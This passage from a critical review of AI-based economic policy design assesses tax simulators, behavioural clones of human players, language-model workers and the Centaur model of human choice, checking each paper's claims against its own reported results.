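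Productivity changes slowly. At the published settings, half of a lucky or unlucky shock remains after about 38 years. A household also has a 2.2-in-a-million chance each year of becoming a "super-star", about 504 times as productive as average. Population size matters partly because this is so rare. Over 300 years, the chance that at least one of 100 households becomes a super-star is about 6%, whereas among 10,000 households it should happen six or seven times.

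A single firm produces output $K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$ from capital *K* and labour *L*. Wages rise when there is more capital per worker, and the capital comes from households' savings. A tax on wealth can therefore lower wages by discouraging saving, an effect that Gather-Trade-Build cannot represent.

The planner sets five numbers each year: two for income tax, two for wealth tax, and the share of output that the government spends. A consumption tax stays at 6.5%. The income tax has the marginal rate

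$$1-(1-\tau)\,i^{-\xi}$$

If ξ is zero, everyone faces the flat rate τ. A positive ξ makes the rate rise with income. The schedule is smoother than the AI Economist's seven brackets, but the rate can only move in one direction as income grows, so TaxAI's planner cannot choose a rate that peaks at middle incomes. The planner also observes only the wage and the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest tenth and the poorest half, so it cannot tailor a rate to one rich builder, as the AI Economist's planner could.

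Households' starting wealth comes from the 2022 US Survey of Consumer Finances. An episode lasts up to 300 years but ends early if a household goes bankrupt, inequality passes a threshold, or consumption and public spending exceed output.

Mi and colleagues compared seven RL algorithms with two other methods, an untaxed "free market" and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates. When the goal was economic growth, output per head came out as follows, in millions:

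| Households | Free market | Genetic algorithm | Best RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 170 | 32 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 15 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | no result | 20 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | no result | 17 |

They conclude that RL surpasses traditional methods, but the table supports this only for large populations. With ten households, the genetic algorithm produced five times as much as the best RL algorithm, and with 100, only three of the seven RL algorithms beat it. RL's advantage is that some of the algorithms still run with populations so large that the genetic algorithm gives no result, although only two of the seven reached 10,000 households. A better result from RL also doesn't necessarily mean a better tax, because RL trains the households as well as the government, while the genetic algorithm's households follow a formula for work and saving.

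The most quoted finding is that households learned to avoid tax, though the experiment doesn't show that tax was their motive. Mi and colleagues put three kinds of household in the same environment for 300 simulated years. One kind acted at random, one followed the genetic algorithm's formula, and one had trained with an RL algorithm called MADDPG. The trained households paid the least tax and had the highest utility, and they tended to work and consume less. Mi and colleagues call this tax evasion, but they describe no way for a household to hide income. Even "avoidance" may be too strong, since households that prefer leisure earn less and so pay less tax. To show that the households were responding to tax, Mi and colleagues would need to change the rates and see whether the same households changed their hours.

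The trained households also behave unlike any real population. Survey data set only their starting conditions, not their later behavior. When the same algorithm was used to pursue growth, the richest tenth consumed eight times their annual income. The next 40% earned more than the richest tenth, consumed less than a tenth of their income, and paid more in tax than they earned.

### Replacing households with a distribution

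Larger populations are hard to learn from because the planner's network has to judge a policy by what everyone is doing. In TaxAI, each household adds four numbers (savings, productivity, hours and saving rate), so 1,000 households add 4,000. Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, avoid this with a mean-field method, which replaces the list of households with their distribution:

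$$Q(s,a,\text{all households})\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde Q(s,a,s_i,a_i)$$

Q estimates the planner's future reward when it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ describe household *i*. The method uses one small network, $\tilde Q$, to score each household, then averages the scores. The network stays the same size however many households there are, and a sample of them is enough. All households share one strategy, but they act differently because their savings and productivity differ. The method suits a tax on millions of people, where no individual has much effect on the economy. It would work poorly in Gather-Trade-Build, where one builder can change the price of wood.

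The "Stackelberg" in the method's name means that a leader moves first and followers respond. In training, households learn their best response to a fixed government strategy, then the government learns, and the cycle repeats. The researchers measured how far everyone's strategy was from a best response, a check that the AI Economist lacks. With 100 households, this gap was 0.002, but it rose to 3.161 when the government and households learned independently. Without the mean-field approximation, welfare fell from 98 to 54 out of 100.

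They then compared taxes inside TaxAI, with growth as the government's goal:

| Policy | Welfare, 100 households (maximum 100) | Welfare, 1,000 households (maximum 1,000) | Years survived, 100 households | Years survived, 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 33.0 | 334.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Saez tax | 73.8 | 498.9 | 300 | 100.6 |
| US federal tax | 94.2 | 351.2 | 289.6 | 1.0 |
| AI Economist, first trained to imitate real data | 97.2 | no result | 299.6 | no result |
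| Mean-field method | 96.9 | 968.9 | 300 | 300 |

With 100 households, the pretrained AI Economist achieved slightly higher welfare than the mean-field method, contrary to the claim in the text that the mean-field method did best at both sizes. With 1,000 households, the mean-field method was far ahead. Under it, the economy also recovered fastest from a simulated crisis that destroyed half of every household's wealth, with income and consumption back to normal after about five years.

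These results are good as internal checks but hard to believe as a picture of an economy. Under the US federal tax, the simulated economy lasts 290 years with 100 households but only one year with 1,000, whereas the real United States has over 100 million households and has not collapsed. Output per head under that tax is 488 billion in the smaller economy and 141,000 in the larger. Under the mean-field method it is about ten trillion. TaxAI's published equations include no technical progress, and doubling output with labour unchanged requires eight times as much capital, so growth on this scale probably reflects a fault in the simulator or in how it measures output.

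A further experiment mixed households using the learned strategy with households that imitate real data. Those using the strategy ended up with more wealth and utility, and output rose with their share of the population. Mi and colleagues conclude that the government should encourage people to adopt the strategy. But a government sets taxes and does not decide how much each family works and saves, so the most relevant case for a finance ministry is the one where no household has adopted the strategy. Output was lowest in that case.

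*EconGym* (Mi, Yang et al., 2025) extends this line of work from taxes to a range of policy questions. A user assembles an economy from 11 types of participant: two kinds of household, three government bodies (a tax authority, a central bank and a pension authority), two kinds of bank and four kinds of firm. One kind of household lives forever, and the other ages and retires, which is necessary for studying pensions. The user then sets how each participant chooses its actions, for example by RL, a language model, a fixed rule or a standard economic solver. The platform comes with 25 example problems, from delayed retirement to negative interest rates, and runs with up to 10,000 agents.

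The main advantage of larger simulators is that they let policies interact. A tax that works well at a fixed interest rate may work badly once a central bank reacts to it, and simulators built only for taxes cannot model this. Mi and colleagues report that learning agents guided by classical economic methods did best in complex settings, so the older methods are still useful. Each new module also adds assumptions about how banks, firms or pensioners behave, and errors in those assumptions can combine in more ways in a larger simulator.

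### How much depends on the random seed

A simulation generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, which determines households' luck, the network's initial weights and the actions the network happens to try. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured how much the seed matters in TaxAI. He added a basic income paid to every household, and the planner learns its size as a share of output. In an economy of 100 households, he trained the planner with and without the basic income, on 22 seeds each.

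There are two ways to analyse such runs. Treating them as independent compares the average of one group with the average of the other. Pairing them compares the two policies seed by seed, so that luck common to both cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{paired}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{independent}) - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

Here *n* is the number of seeds, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the results with and without the basic income. When the planner aimed at both output and equality, Sharma found these effects:

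| Outcome | Effect of basic income | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient of income | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per head (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

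Both analyses give the same estimated effects, but only the paired analysis is precise enough to detect the fall in wealth inequality. For that outcome, the interval from the independent analysis is 4.6 times as wide, so it would need about 21 times as many runs to match the paired analysis's precision.

Sharma tentatively suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct fiscal regimes, depending largely on the seed. In his account, adding a basic income shifts the result only a little within the same regime. Under the combined objective, the typical difference in output between the two policies on one seed was only about 6% of the variation across seeds. If he is right, a single run shows one of several taxes the planner might have learned. The AI Economist's repeated runs produced much more similar schedules, so the problem may be worse in some simulators than in others.

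This matters for claimed gains because most studies use far fewer than 22 seeds. Going by Sharma's figures, an independent comparison with five runs per policy would have an interval of about ±0.12 for the wealth Gini. In TaxAI's original comparison on social welfare, the seven RL algorithms had wealth Ginis between 0.48 and 0.62. If training varied as much there, most of the differences between them could be due to chance. The mean-field study averages ten test runs, which leave out the variation between training runs if they all used the same trained networks.

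The very large differences in these papers would hold despite such doubts, as would gains that persist across many training runs. Pairing helps only when a seed pushes both policies in the same direction, which is less likely when the two come from different algorithms. Even a precise estimate of what basic income does in TaxAI applies only to TaxAI, and Sharma makes no policy claim from it.

### A pandemic simulation fitted to records

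*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the AI Economist's training method to a problem with much better records. The planner is the US federal government, and below it are the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each state chooses how strict its COVID-19 restrictions are, on a ten-point scale, and can change them once every 28 days. Every 90 days, the federal government sets a daily payment to residents of between $0 and about $55 per person.

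The disease model divides each state's population into susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated people. The number of new infections per day is

$$\beta_t\,\frac{S_t\,I_t}{n}, \qquad \beta_t=\beta^0+\beta^{\pi}\,\pi_{t-29}$$

where *S* and *I* are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, *n* is the population, and π is how strict the restrictions were 29 days earlier. The researchers chose this delay because it gave the strongest correlation in the data. One infected person in 14 leaves the infected group each day, and 2% of those who leave it die.

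In the economic model, tightening restrictions raises unemployment, though the effect fades over time. Each working person adds about $321 a day to output. The researchers estimated the responses to restrictions from data up to November 2020, used December data to adjust settings, and kept the first four months of 2021 for testing.

This last step checks the model against external data, which is rare in this field. Given the restrictions that states imposed, the model accounted for 54% of the variance in unemployment in 2021 and 35% of the variance in deaths. That is respectable for such a simple model, but it leaves most of the variation in deaths unexplained. The check also covers only the policies that states chose, not the different ones that the planner later proposed.

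### Inferring what governments wanted

The researchers tried to infer the planner's objective from what governments did. They gave each government a health index H, which falls with deaths, and an economic index E. Leaving everything open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing everything gives H = 1 and E = 0. Welfare is αH + (1 − α)E, where α is the weight on health.

To find α, they assumed that the best achievable combinations lie on a curve, $E=(1-H)^x$, and chose *x* so that the curve passes through the actual outcome. They then took the α for which that outcome is the best point on the curve, which works out as

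$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\frac{x\,E}{1-H}$$

Suppose a state's real restrictions scored H = 0.6 and E = 0.7. Then *x* is about 0.39, the right-hand side is 0.68, and α is about 0.41.

This is a clever way to avoid choosing the weights by hand, but it assumes that no government could have done better by its own standards. The study then reports that the learned policy did better. If so, the real outcomes were not on the curve, and the weights inferred from it may not reflect what anyone wanted. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a real application should start by deciding what welfare means. They also train policies for a range of other weights.

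### What the learned policy changed

In the simulation, the learned policy imposed stricter rules than the real policies at the start of the pandemic and relaxed them sooner. Average unemployment was higher, but considerably fewer people died. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher, and welfare improved in 33 of the 51 state-level jurisdictions.

The planner also cut federal payments from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion. This cut depends heavily on the planner's objective. A payment raises a state's economic index, which makes the state more willing to close businesses. At the federal level, however, each dollar paid out costs at least a dollar in borrowing, so payments add nothing to national output. The model has no individual households, so the objective leaves out benefits such as helping a laid-off waiter pay the rent. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal government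 put on health relative to the economy, average payments rose to $4.4 trillion. Because the payments are so sensitive to this weight, the result is not much of a guide to how large they should be.

To test robustness, Trott and colleagues altered the fitted model without retraining the planner. They varied the effect of restrictions on transmission by up to 15% either way, and their effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned policy kept its lead over the real policies in most combinations and lost it only when both effects were far from their fitted values. This is useful evidence that the result would survive small calibration errors, but weaker evidence that it would survive a wrong model. Every variation uses the same equations, in which infections never cross state lines, the virus has only one variant, and people never tire of restrictions.

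The planner also started in March 2020 with information that no real government had, because its model was fitted to data from the rest of that year. Trott and colleagues argue that these data stand in for the expert knowledge available at the time, but experts then disagreed about many of the quantities that are assumed to be known in the model.

The Lucas critique also applies to this study. State governments learn to respond to federal payments, but their residents do not learn. A fixed equation, estimated under the policies of 2020, determines how restrictions change residents' behaviour. Some people stayed at home that year because they feared infection, regardless of the rules, so the equation may overstate the rules' effect. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation could be spurious and do not endorse using the learned policies in practice.

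### Workers played by language models

The LLM Economist uses a language model to simulate workers, in the hope that it might capture behavior a fixed equation leaves out, since its training text includes a great deal about how people think about work and money. Karten and colleagues draw each worker's skill from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and add a short biography to the worker's instructions, with an age, an occupation and opinions about tax. One worker is a 32-year-old technology entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who considers paying them a civic duty.

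Most experiments have 100 workers, all played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. At each step, a worker reads its recent history and chooses its weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Its income is its hours multiplied by its skill. The planner is also a language model. At the start of each tax year, it reads a summary of incomes and utilities along with the best taxes found so far, and it can move each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The government returns all revenue in equal payments.

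Both sides learn only through text, in a growing record of what was tried and how well it did, while their network weights stay fixed. The planner reached 84.9% of the best known welfare when its instructions told it both to try new taxes and to settle on good ones, but only 63.0% without the second instruction. It also did better when workers had more time to adapt, reaching 62.3% with tax years of 8 steps and 90.0% with 128 steps.

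Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions, but it did worse in their results. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% above the US federal tax, and the schedule labelled "Saez" scored 114% above it. The Saez schedule also scored higher with three brackets. The seven-bracket schedule is only loosely a Saez solution, because Karten and colleagues found it by searching a grid of taxes around the planner's own solution. They therefore showed that a language model can find a fairly good tax by trial and error, and that a simple search starting from that tax finds a better one. As with the AI Economist's utility results, the percentages show only which tax did better.

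In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Nobody had programmed the majority to exploit the minority. In a society of 100 workers, the elected planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won.

### Do these workers respond to taxes as people do?

In the basic version of the LLM Economist, the researchers' utility formula already implies how many hours each worker should work. The researchers also instruct each worker which way to adjust its hours, for example to work more if working less lowered its utility. A worker who follows this advice well ends up near the hours the formula implies, with or without a biography. Using a language model to compute these hours is slow. With 1,000 workers, one step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors.

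In the other version, the language model also judges whether its character is satisfied with the current tax, and an unsatisfied worker loses utility. For instance, the model playing the entrepreneur calculates that she keeps 68% of her next dollar, compares this with a target of 65%, and reports that she is satisfied. This could capture something that a standard formula misses, such as resentment at an unfair tax. But her biography already specifies what she would resent, and the researchers set the penalty so that being one bracket away from her preferred tax halves her utility, which is a larger effect than a tax bracket can have on most people's well-being.

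The close match to census data does not show that the simulated workers respond realistically to taxes, because it concerns their incomes at a standard 40-hour week, which the researchers put in at the start. Karten and colleagues compare taxes with one another inside the simulation, but do not compare the workers' changes in hours with those that economists have measured after real tax changes. They cite EconAgent, an earlier simulation in which language-model agents reproduced key macroeconomic indicators. This provides only weak external validation here, because a model can match average employment and prices and still predict the wrong response to a tax rise.

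When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the simulation reached 98.2% of the best known welfare instead of 90.0%. GPT-4o was better at optimising, but this may make its simulated workers less realistic, because real people often misjudge their marginal tax rate or cannot choose their hours.

A direct test would be to apply a real country's tax reform to the simulated workers and compare the change in their hours with the change in real workers' hours, group by group. The reform should be recent enough that its effects are not in the language model's training data, since otherwise the model might reproduce the known result. The researchers should also repeat the test without the opinions about tax that they wrote into the biographies, to measure how much those opinions affect the response.

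## Predicting how real people will respond

Researchers can also record what people do and train behavioural clones to imitate it, instead of describing people to a language model. Koster and colleagues trained the Democratic AI planner on clones because training it on live players would have been too slow and expensive. Cloning doesn't require a theory of what people want. However, the clones learn from choices people made under old rules, so they may not accurately predict how people would respond to a new rule designed by the planner.

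### How to build a clone

Democratic AI uses ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier. One player receives an endowment of 10 coins each round, and the other three usually receive fewer.

A clone takes the place of one player. After each round it receives 16 numbers, four for each member of the group: her endowment, her contribution, that contribution as a fraction of her endowment, and her payout. One layer turns these into 64 values and passes them to a recurrent layer, a long short-term memory with 16 units. This layer carries information from round to round, so the clone's next contribution can depend on something that happened several rounds ago. The last layer assigns a probability to each contribution from 0 to 10 coins, excluding any above the player's endowment.

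Probabilities are more useful here than a single best guess because people differ so much. In the first round, most of the richer players contributed none, half or all of their 10 coins. A network that predicted only the average would represent all of them as moderate contributors.

Training raises the probability that the clone gives to what people really did. The measure is cross-entropy, averaged over all recorded contributions $c_t$:

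$$\text{loss}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t)$$

When a player contributes 5 coins, the loss for that round is 0.92 if the clone had given that contribution a 40% probability, and 3.0 if it had given it 5%.

The training data came from pilot experiments. The preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), reports 4,809 ten-round games under various mechanisms and endowments. All four players stayed to the end in only 2,491 of them. In the other 48%, at least one player dropped out and a program making random choices took over, although the published article mentions only "a handful" of such games. The researchers did not train the clones to imitate the program, but the clones did learn from the remaining players' reactions to its random choices.

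Koster and colleagues then checked the clones on 384 new players, under conditions close to those of the final experiment, including two endowment settings missing from the training data. This is a fair check on whether the clones had merely memorised the pilot games, but it is not a fully independent test, because the researchers also used these players' data to choose the network's size and learning rate.

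### Predicting votes

Clones also vote, using the logistic formula given earlier. The formula depends on D, the difference between a player's total payouts under the two mechanisms, each divided by her endowment. Suppose one mechanism pays a player 0.4 coins more in each of ten rounds. If her endowment is 4 coins, D is 1 and the probability that she votes for that mechanism is 80%. If her endowment is 10 coins, D is 0.4 and the probability is 64%.

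Later votes support the formula only in part. In the main experiments, payout relative to endowment predicted players' votes whichever rival the learned mechanism faced. But against two of the four rivals, the absolute number of coins was the statistically stronger predictor, and players also favoured the learned mechanism for reasons the researchers' model did not capture. After voting, players answered questions about the two mechanisms. Their expectation of which one would benefit them personally was by far the best predictor of their vote, but their views on fairness and cooperation also predicted it.

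The preprint makes it possible to compare the clones' votes with real ones. Each range below covers five endowment settings, from very unequal to equal:

| Rival mechanism | Votes for the learned mechanism, clones | Votes for the learned mechanism, people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 60.5–67.5% | 56.8–70.7% |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 52.1–60.6% | 57.5–66.7% |
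| In proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 51.0–51.9% | 43.5–64.5% |

The clones picked the right winner in 14 of the 15 comparisons and missed the vote share by about 5 percentage points on average. They did worst against the liberal egalitarian mechanism. They predicted a narrow win for the learned mechanism in every setting, but real players rejected it when endowments were most unequal and clearly preferred it when endowments were equal. So the clones were accurate enough to roughly guide the planner, but they poorly predicted the size of its majority and which groups would dislike the result.

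### Training the planner on clones

Koster and colleagues first used the clones to choose a rival mechanism for the planner to train against. They ran simulated elections between many hand-designed mechanisms, and the liberal egalitarian one won. For each update to the planner, the computer simulated 512 games under the planner's mechanism and 512 under the rival, matched them in pairs, and collected 2,048 votes. After 10,000 updates, the researchers froze the planner's network and tested it on new people. They then used the games from these tests to train better clones, and could repeat the process.

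Any change to the planner's network affects votes in two ways. It changes how much players receive for what they have already contributed, and it changes what they contribute next. The computer can calculate the first effect exactly, because the payout rule and the voting formula are both known. Contributions come in whole coins and have no slope, so the second effect needs a version of the policy gradient:

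$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\Big|_{c\ \text{fixed}}+J\sum_i\sum_{t=2}^{10}\nabla_\theta\log p(c_{i,t})\Big]$$

J is the number of votes, θ contains the planner's weights, and p is the probability that a clone assigns to its contribution. The sum starts at the second round because nobody has experienced the mechanism before then.

The last term depends on how a clone's probabilities shift when its payouts change. A clone could predict average contributions well but get this response wrong, and training would then push the planner in the wrong direction.

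### Old behaviour and new rules

Clones trained only on games with equal shares would have the same weakness as the fitted model of the public goods game described earlier. They would still make predictions for other ways of dividing the fund, but those predictions would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. The planner can make this worse because it searches for mechanisms that attract many simulated votes, and the clones will overestimate the popularity of some of these.

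Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the field, because researchers need good models of people to find a good mechanism, but need the mechanism to collect the data to build those models. It helps to record games under varied mechanisms, as Koster and colleagues did in their pilots. Clones can sometimes generalise beyond such data. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a later game about a shared pool and found that the clones predicted results under a mechanism absent from their training data.

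Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, tackle the paradox by changing the mechanism and the clones in small alternating steps. The name stands for human-centred mechanism design from zero, since the method starts without earlier data or a hand-designed rival. One cycle has four steps:

1. Groups of four people play two ten-round games, both under the planner's current mechanism, and vote for the game they preferred. In the first cycle the planner's network is random.
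2. The researchers train new clones on all the games and votes so far.
3. The planner trains for 2,000 updates in simulated elections against a copy of itself.
4. The researchers hold simulated elections between all the versions so far. If the newest still gains a worthwhile number of votes, the cycle begins again with new people. Otherwise it ends.

Asking people to choose between two games that use the same mechanism is useful because players behave differently in each, so the games turn out differently. A few generous early contributions might set off more giving in one game, while the fund might collapse in the other. Votes show which kind of game people liked, and the planner can then make that kind more common.

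The method also learns how people vote instead of assuming that relative payouts decide their votes. Its voting model takes the 120 numbers that describe a game (endowment, contribution and payout for four players over ten rounds), gives each a weight and adds them up. The model can therefore pick up motives the researchers didn't think of. However, a weighted sum cannot represent some plausible motives, such as a dislike of being much richer or much poorer than the others.

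The number of updates in each cycle is a compromise. More updates move the mechanism further before people play under it, so the clones have to extrapolate more, but fewer updates require more cycles and more participants. The researchers allowed 10,000 updates in the last cycle.

### What HCMD-zero achieved

The process took seven cycles and 1,656 people, in batches of 42 to 101 groups, and cost about $40,000. It used 1,242 games, about a quarter as many as the Democratic AI pilots, and arrived at a similar mechanism. Over the cycles, the planner gave free riders a smaller share of the fund. For example, if the richest player had 10 coins and contributed nothing, while the others had 8 coins and contributed 2 each, the mechanism from the fourth cycle gave her about 17% of the fund and the one from the seventh gave her 6.1%.

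Balaguer and colleagues then tested the final version on new players against the liberal egalitarian mechanism. It received 54.3% of the votes, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Contributions, total output and inequality were about the same under both. Tacchetti and colleagues more generously describe the mechanism as more popular than "strong baseline social planning policies", although the test had only one rival. The result suggests that HCMD-zero, with less data and less prior knowledge, roughly matched the earlier planner, which received 54.5% of the votes against the same rival in a large sample. That is useful, but it does not show that the iterative method finds better mechanisms.

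The steady improvement from one cycle to the next is also a simulated result. Clones voted in the elections between versions, and people voted only on the final version, which they compared with a different mechanism.

Balaguer and colleagues did find signs that behaviour changes with the mechanism. Their clones predicted later batches of data progressively worse. On their scale, clones trained on the first two batches had an error of 23.3% in predicting contributions in the fourth batch, and clones trained on the first three had an error of 13.8%. This fits their argument, but it may also reflect how the clones were trained and scored. The second set trained on 169 groups and the first on only 118, and the benchmark for the scale was a set of clones trained on the fourth batch itself, so some of the gap would appear even if people had not changed. Training each set of clones on the same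 amount of data, and scoring all of them on groups that none had seen, would separate the two explanations.

The largest obstacle to using this approach for real policy is the first step, because people have to live under unfinished mechanisms, starting with a random one. That is harmless when only a few coins are at stake, but it would be unacceptable for income tax. Balaguer and colleagues suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from simulated data. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from the mechanism that would be best for rational players.

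### Imitating choices or inferring motives

Instead of imitating behaviour, researchers can work out what people want and assume they pursue it. The simplest version assumes that they want money. Koster and colleagues built such "rational players" for comparison. Each has a generosity $g$, which sets her contribution, and adjusts it after every round in whatever direction would have earned her more:

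$$c_{i,t}=\frac{e_i}{1+\exp(-g_{i,t})},\qquad g_{i,t+1}=g_{i,t}+\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_{i,t}}\big(y_{i,t}+e_i-c_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is her endowment, $y_{i,t}$ is her payout and $\alpha_i$ is her learning rate, which is drawn at random. Suppose the fund pays equal shares and she contributes 5 of her 10 coins. With a learning rate of 1, she contributes only 1.8 coins in the next round, and most of these players have a higher learning rate. Real players preferred the mechanism trained on clones to one trained on these rational players.

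A more careful version estimates motives from choices. Ana might value each coin another player receives at *a* coins, with *a* between 0 and 1. Under equal shares, contributing a coin costs her 0.6 and gives the others 1.2 in total, so she contributes only if *a* is above 0.5. If she has always contributed nothing, her records are consistent with both *a* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.4. Under a new mechanism that returns one-third of the fund in proportion to contributions, each coin costs her only 0.2 and gives the others 0.8, so she contributes if *a* is above 0.25. She would therefore start contributing if *a* is 0.4 but not if it is 0.1, and her past choices can't show which estimate is right.

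Economists call this an identifiability problem, and Tacchetti and colleagues point out that it affects both approaches. People rarely make choices that are bad for them under the current rules, so the records contain little evidence of how they value the alternatives. Similarly, if contributions and payouts always rose together in the records, a clone can't be trained to separate their effects on how much people gave later. Both problems shrink when researchers observe people under a wider range of mechanisms.

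The Lucas critique affects the two approaches differently. A clone is a fitted relationship between what people experienced and what they did, much like those in the forecasting models Lucas criticised, so it is reliable only for policies that resemble those in its data. A model of motives can predict a new response to a new policy, which is close to what Lucas recommended, but only if the motives themselves stay the same. A taste for money is more likely to stay the same than generosity is, since people may give more willingly under a mechanism they consider fair.

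Tacchetti and colleagues add that imitation will miss shifts between equilibria, such as the spread of the telephone. Suppose everyone in a village of 50 would buy a telephone once ten people had one. If only eight people have one, the records will contain 42 people who never buy. A subsidy that adds two owners would lead the other 40 to buy, but a clone trained on those records would predict only two more telephones.

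Imitation might capture this if the data included other villages with more owners. Clones could then learn that people buy when many of their neighbours have, and a simulated village of clones might go from few owners to many as a real one would. A model of motives does not need such examples if it includes how a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. But if the village could settle at either few owners or many, that model still doesn't determine which it will reach.

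### Players who try to beat the system

All these methods treat recorded behaviour as honest, but people who know how the system works may have reasons to mislead it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe two such risks but do not report testing either.

People may exploit a mechanism that is already in use. Tacchetti and colleagues think it may well be possible to train an artificial player that seriously disrupts a learned mechanism, and compare this with the small, deliberate changes to a picture that make an image classifier fail. To test for this, researchers could freeze the mechanism, fill three places with clones, train a fourth player by RL to maximise its own income, and measure how much it gains and the others lose. RegretNet similarly searches for profitable lies in auctions. Such a search would miss tricks that only people think of, like the blocking and trapping in the AI Economist's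 experiment.

People may also act strategically while researchers are collecting the training data. If a tax authority plans to set rates from observed behaviour, high earners could cut their work sharply after a trial tax rise to appear more sensitive to tax than they are, then pay a lower rate for years. With the figures used earlier, the Saez formula gives a rate of 50% if the elasticity of income is 0.4, but 31% if it is 0.87. High earners would need to coordinate, because one person's behaviour hardly affects the estimate in a large population, but a single firm might be able to shift it in an industry with only a few firms.

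The voting procedure in Democratic AI, described earlier, gave players no reason to vote against their preference for the next game, but it did not address attempts to influence later mechanisms. HCMD-zero is, in principle, more vulnerable to such attempts. Both candidates in its training votes were the same mechanism, so a vote could affect only future versions, not which mechanism the group played next. Balaguer and colleagues list strategic voting as a limitation.

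Neither experiment gave players much reason to try to distort the data. Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to keep people from joining more than once, so a player who did so would almost never have played under the resulting mechanism. These participants' good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how taxpayers or companies would behave, because they would have to live with the result.

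The same techniques can also work against people. Tacchetti and colleagues cite an experiment that used repeated rounds of data collection and imitation to train a network that undermined people's choices in a simple gambling task. If a planner's objective is badly chosen, its best policy could likewise be to exploit people's mistakes.

### General models of human choice

Every new game or policy needs its own clones, and collecting the data for them is expensive. A general model that could predict behaviour in any experiment would avoid much of this cost. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present a candidate called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They left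 the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded participants' choices, not the instructions around them.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

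The tests on unfamiliar experiments matter more for policy, because a new policy is an unfamiliar situation. Centaur had trained on games with two slot machines, and on some with more than three, but never on one with exactly three. On such a game its loss was 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for a specialised model. It also predicted choices well in several kinds of task it had not trained on, including economic games, which is a wider range than any game-specific clone covers. But adding a slot machine is a much smaller change than altering how group members' earnings depend on one another.

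Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole game. A prediction test gives the model the person's real choices up to that point, whereas a simulation gives it its own earlier choices, so errors can build up. If errors lowered a simulated player's contribution by a further 3% each round, it would be 26% too low after ten rounds. Planners train on simulations, so they need models that stay accurate over a whole game.

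The evidence on Centaur is mixed. Binz and colleagues ran simulations in three tasks and found that its behaviour resembled people's, including the differences between individuals. In one task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) confirms that Centaur predicts choices accurately, but finds that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human data, and concludes that it is not yet a reliable substitute for participants. One of the paper's tests belonged to a family of tasks on which Centaur had trained, so unfamiliarity does not easily explain the result. A planner would need simulations of a group whose members respond to one another under a changing mechanism, and none of Binz and colleagues' three simulations involved one.

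Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that two systems can produce the same answers by entirely different processes, so matching human choices does not show that a model reaches them as humans do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* accepts that an opaque model could still make a useful synthetic participant. But the Lucas critique suggests why the process matters to a planner, since a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons may stop giving them when the policy changes. The same concern applies to the language-model workers in the LLM Economist.

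Centaur's size is also a problem, since it has about 70 billion weights and a Democratic AI clone has roughly 6,500. Training the Democratic AI planner took 10,000 updates with 1,024 games each, or about 410 million simulated contributions, which would take far more computing power with a large language model. Centaur also takes payouts as text, which makes it harder than with a small clone to calculate how a slightly higher payout would change its choices.

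A more practical use of a general model would be to have it play the first few hundred games, then train small clones on the results. The first mechanism tested on people would then be a reasonable guess instead of a random one, and their choices could replace the simulated ones from then on.

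## Redistribution rules trained to win votes

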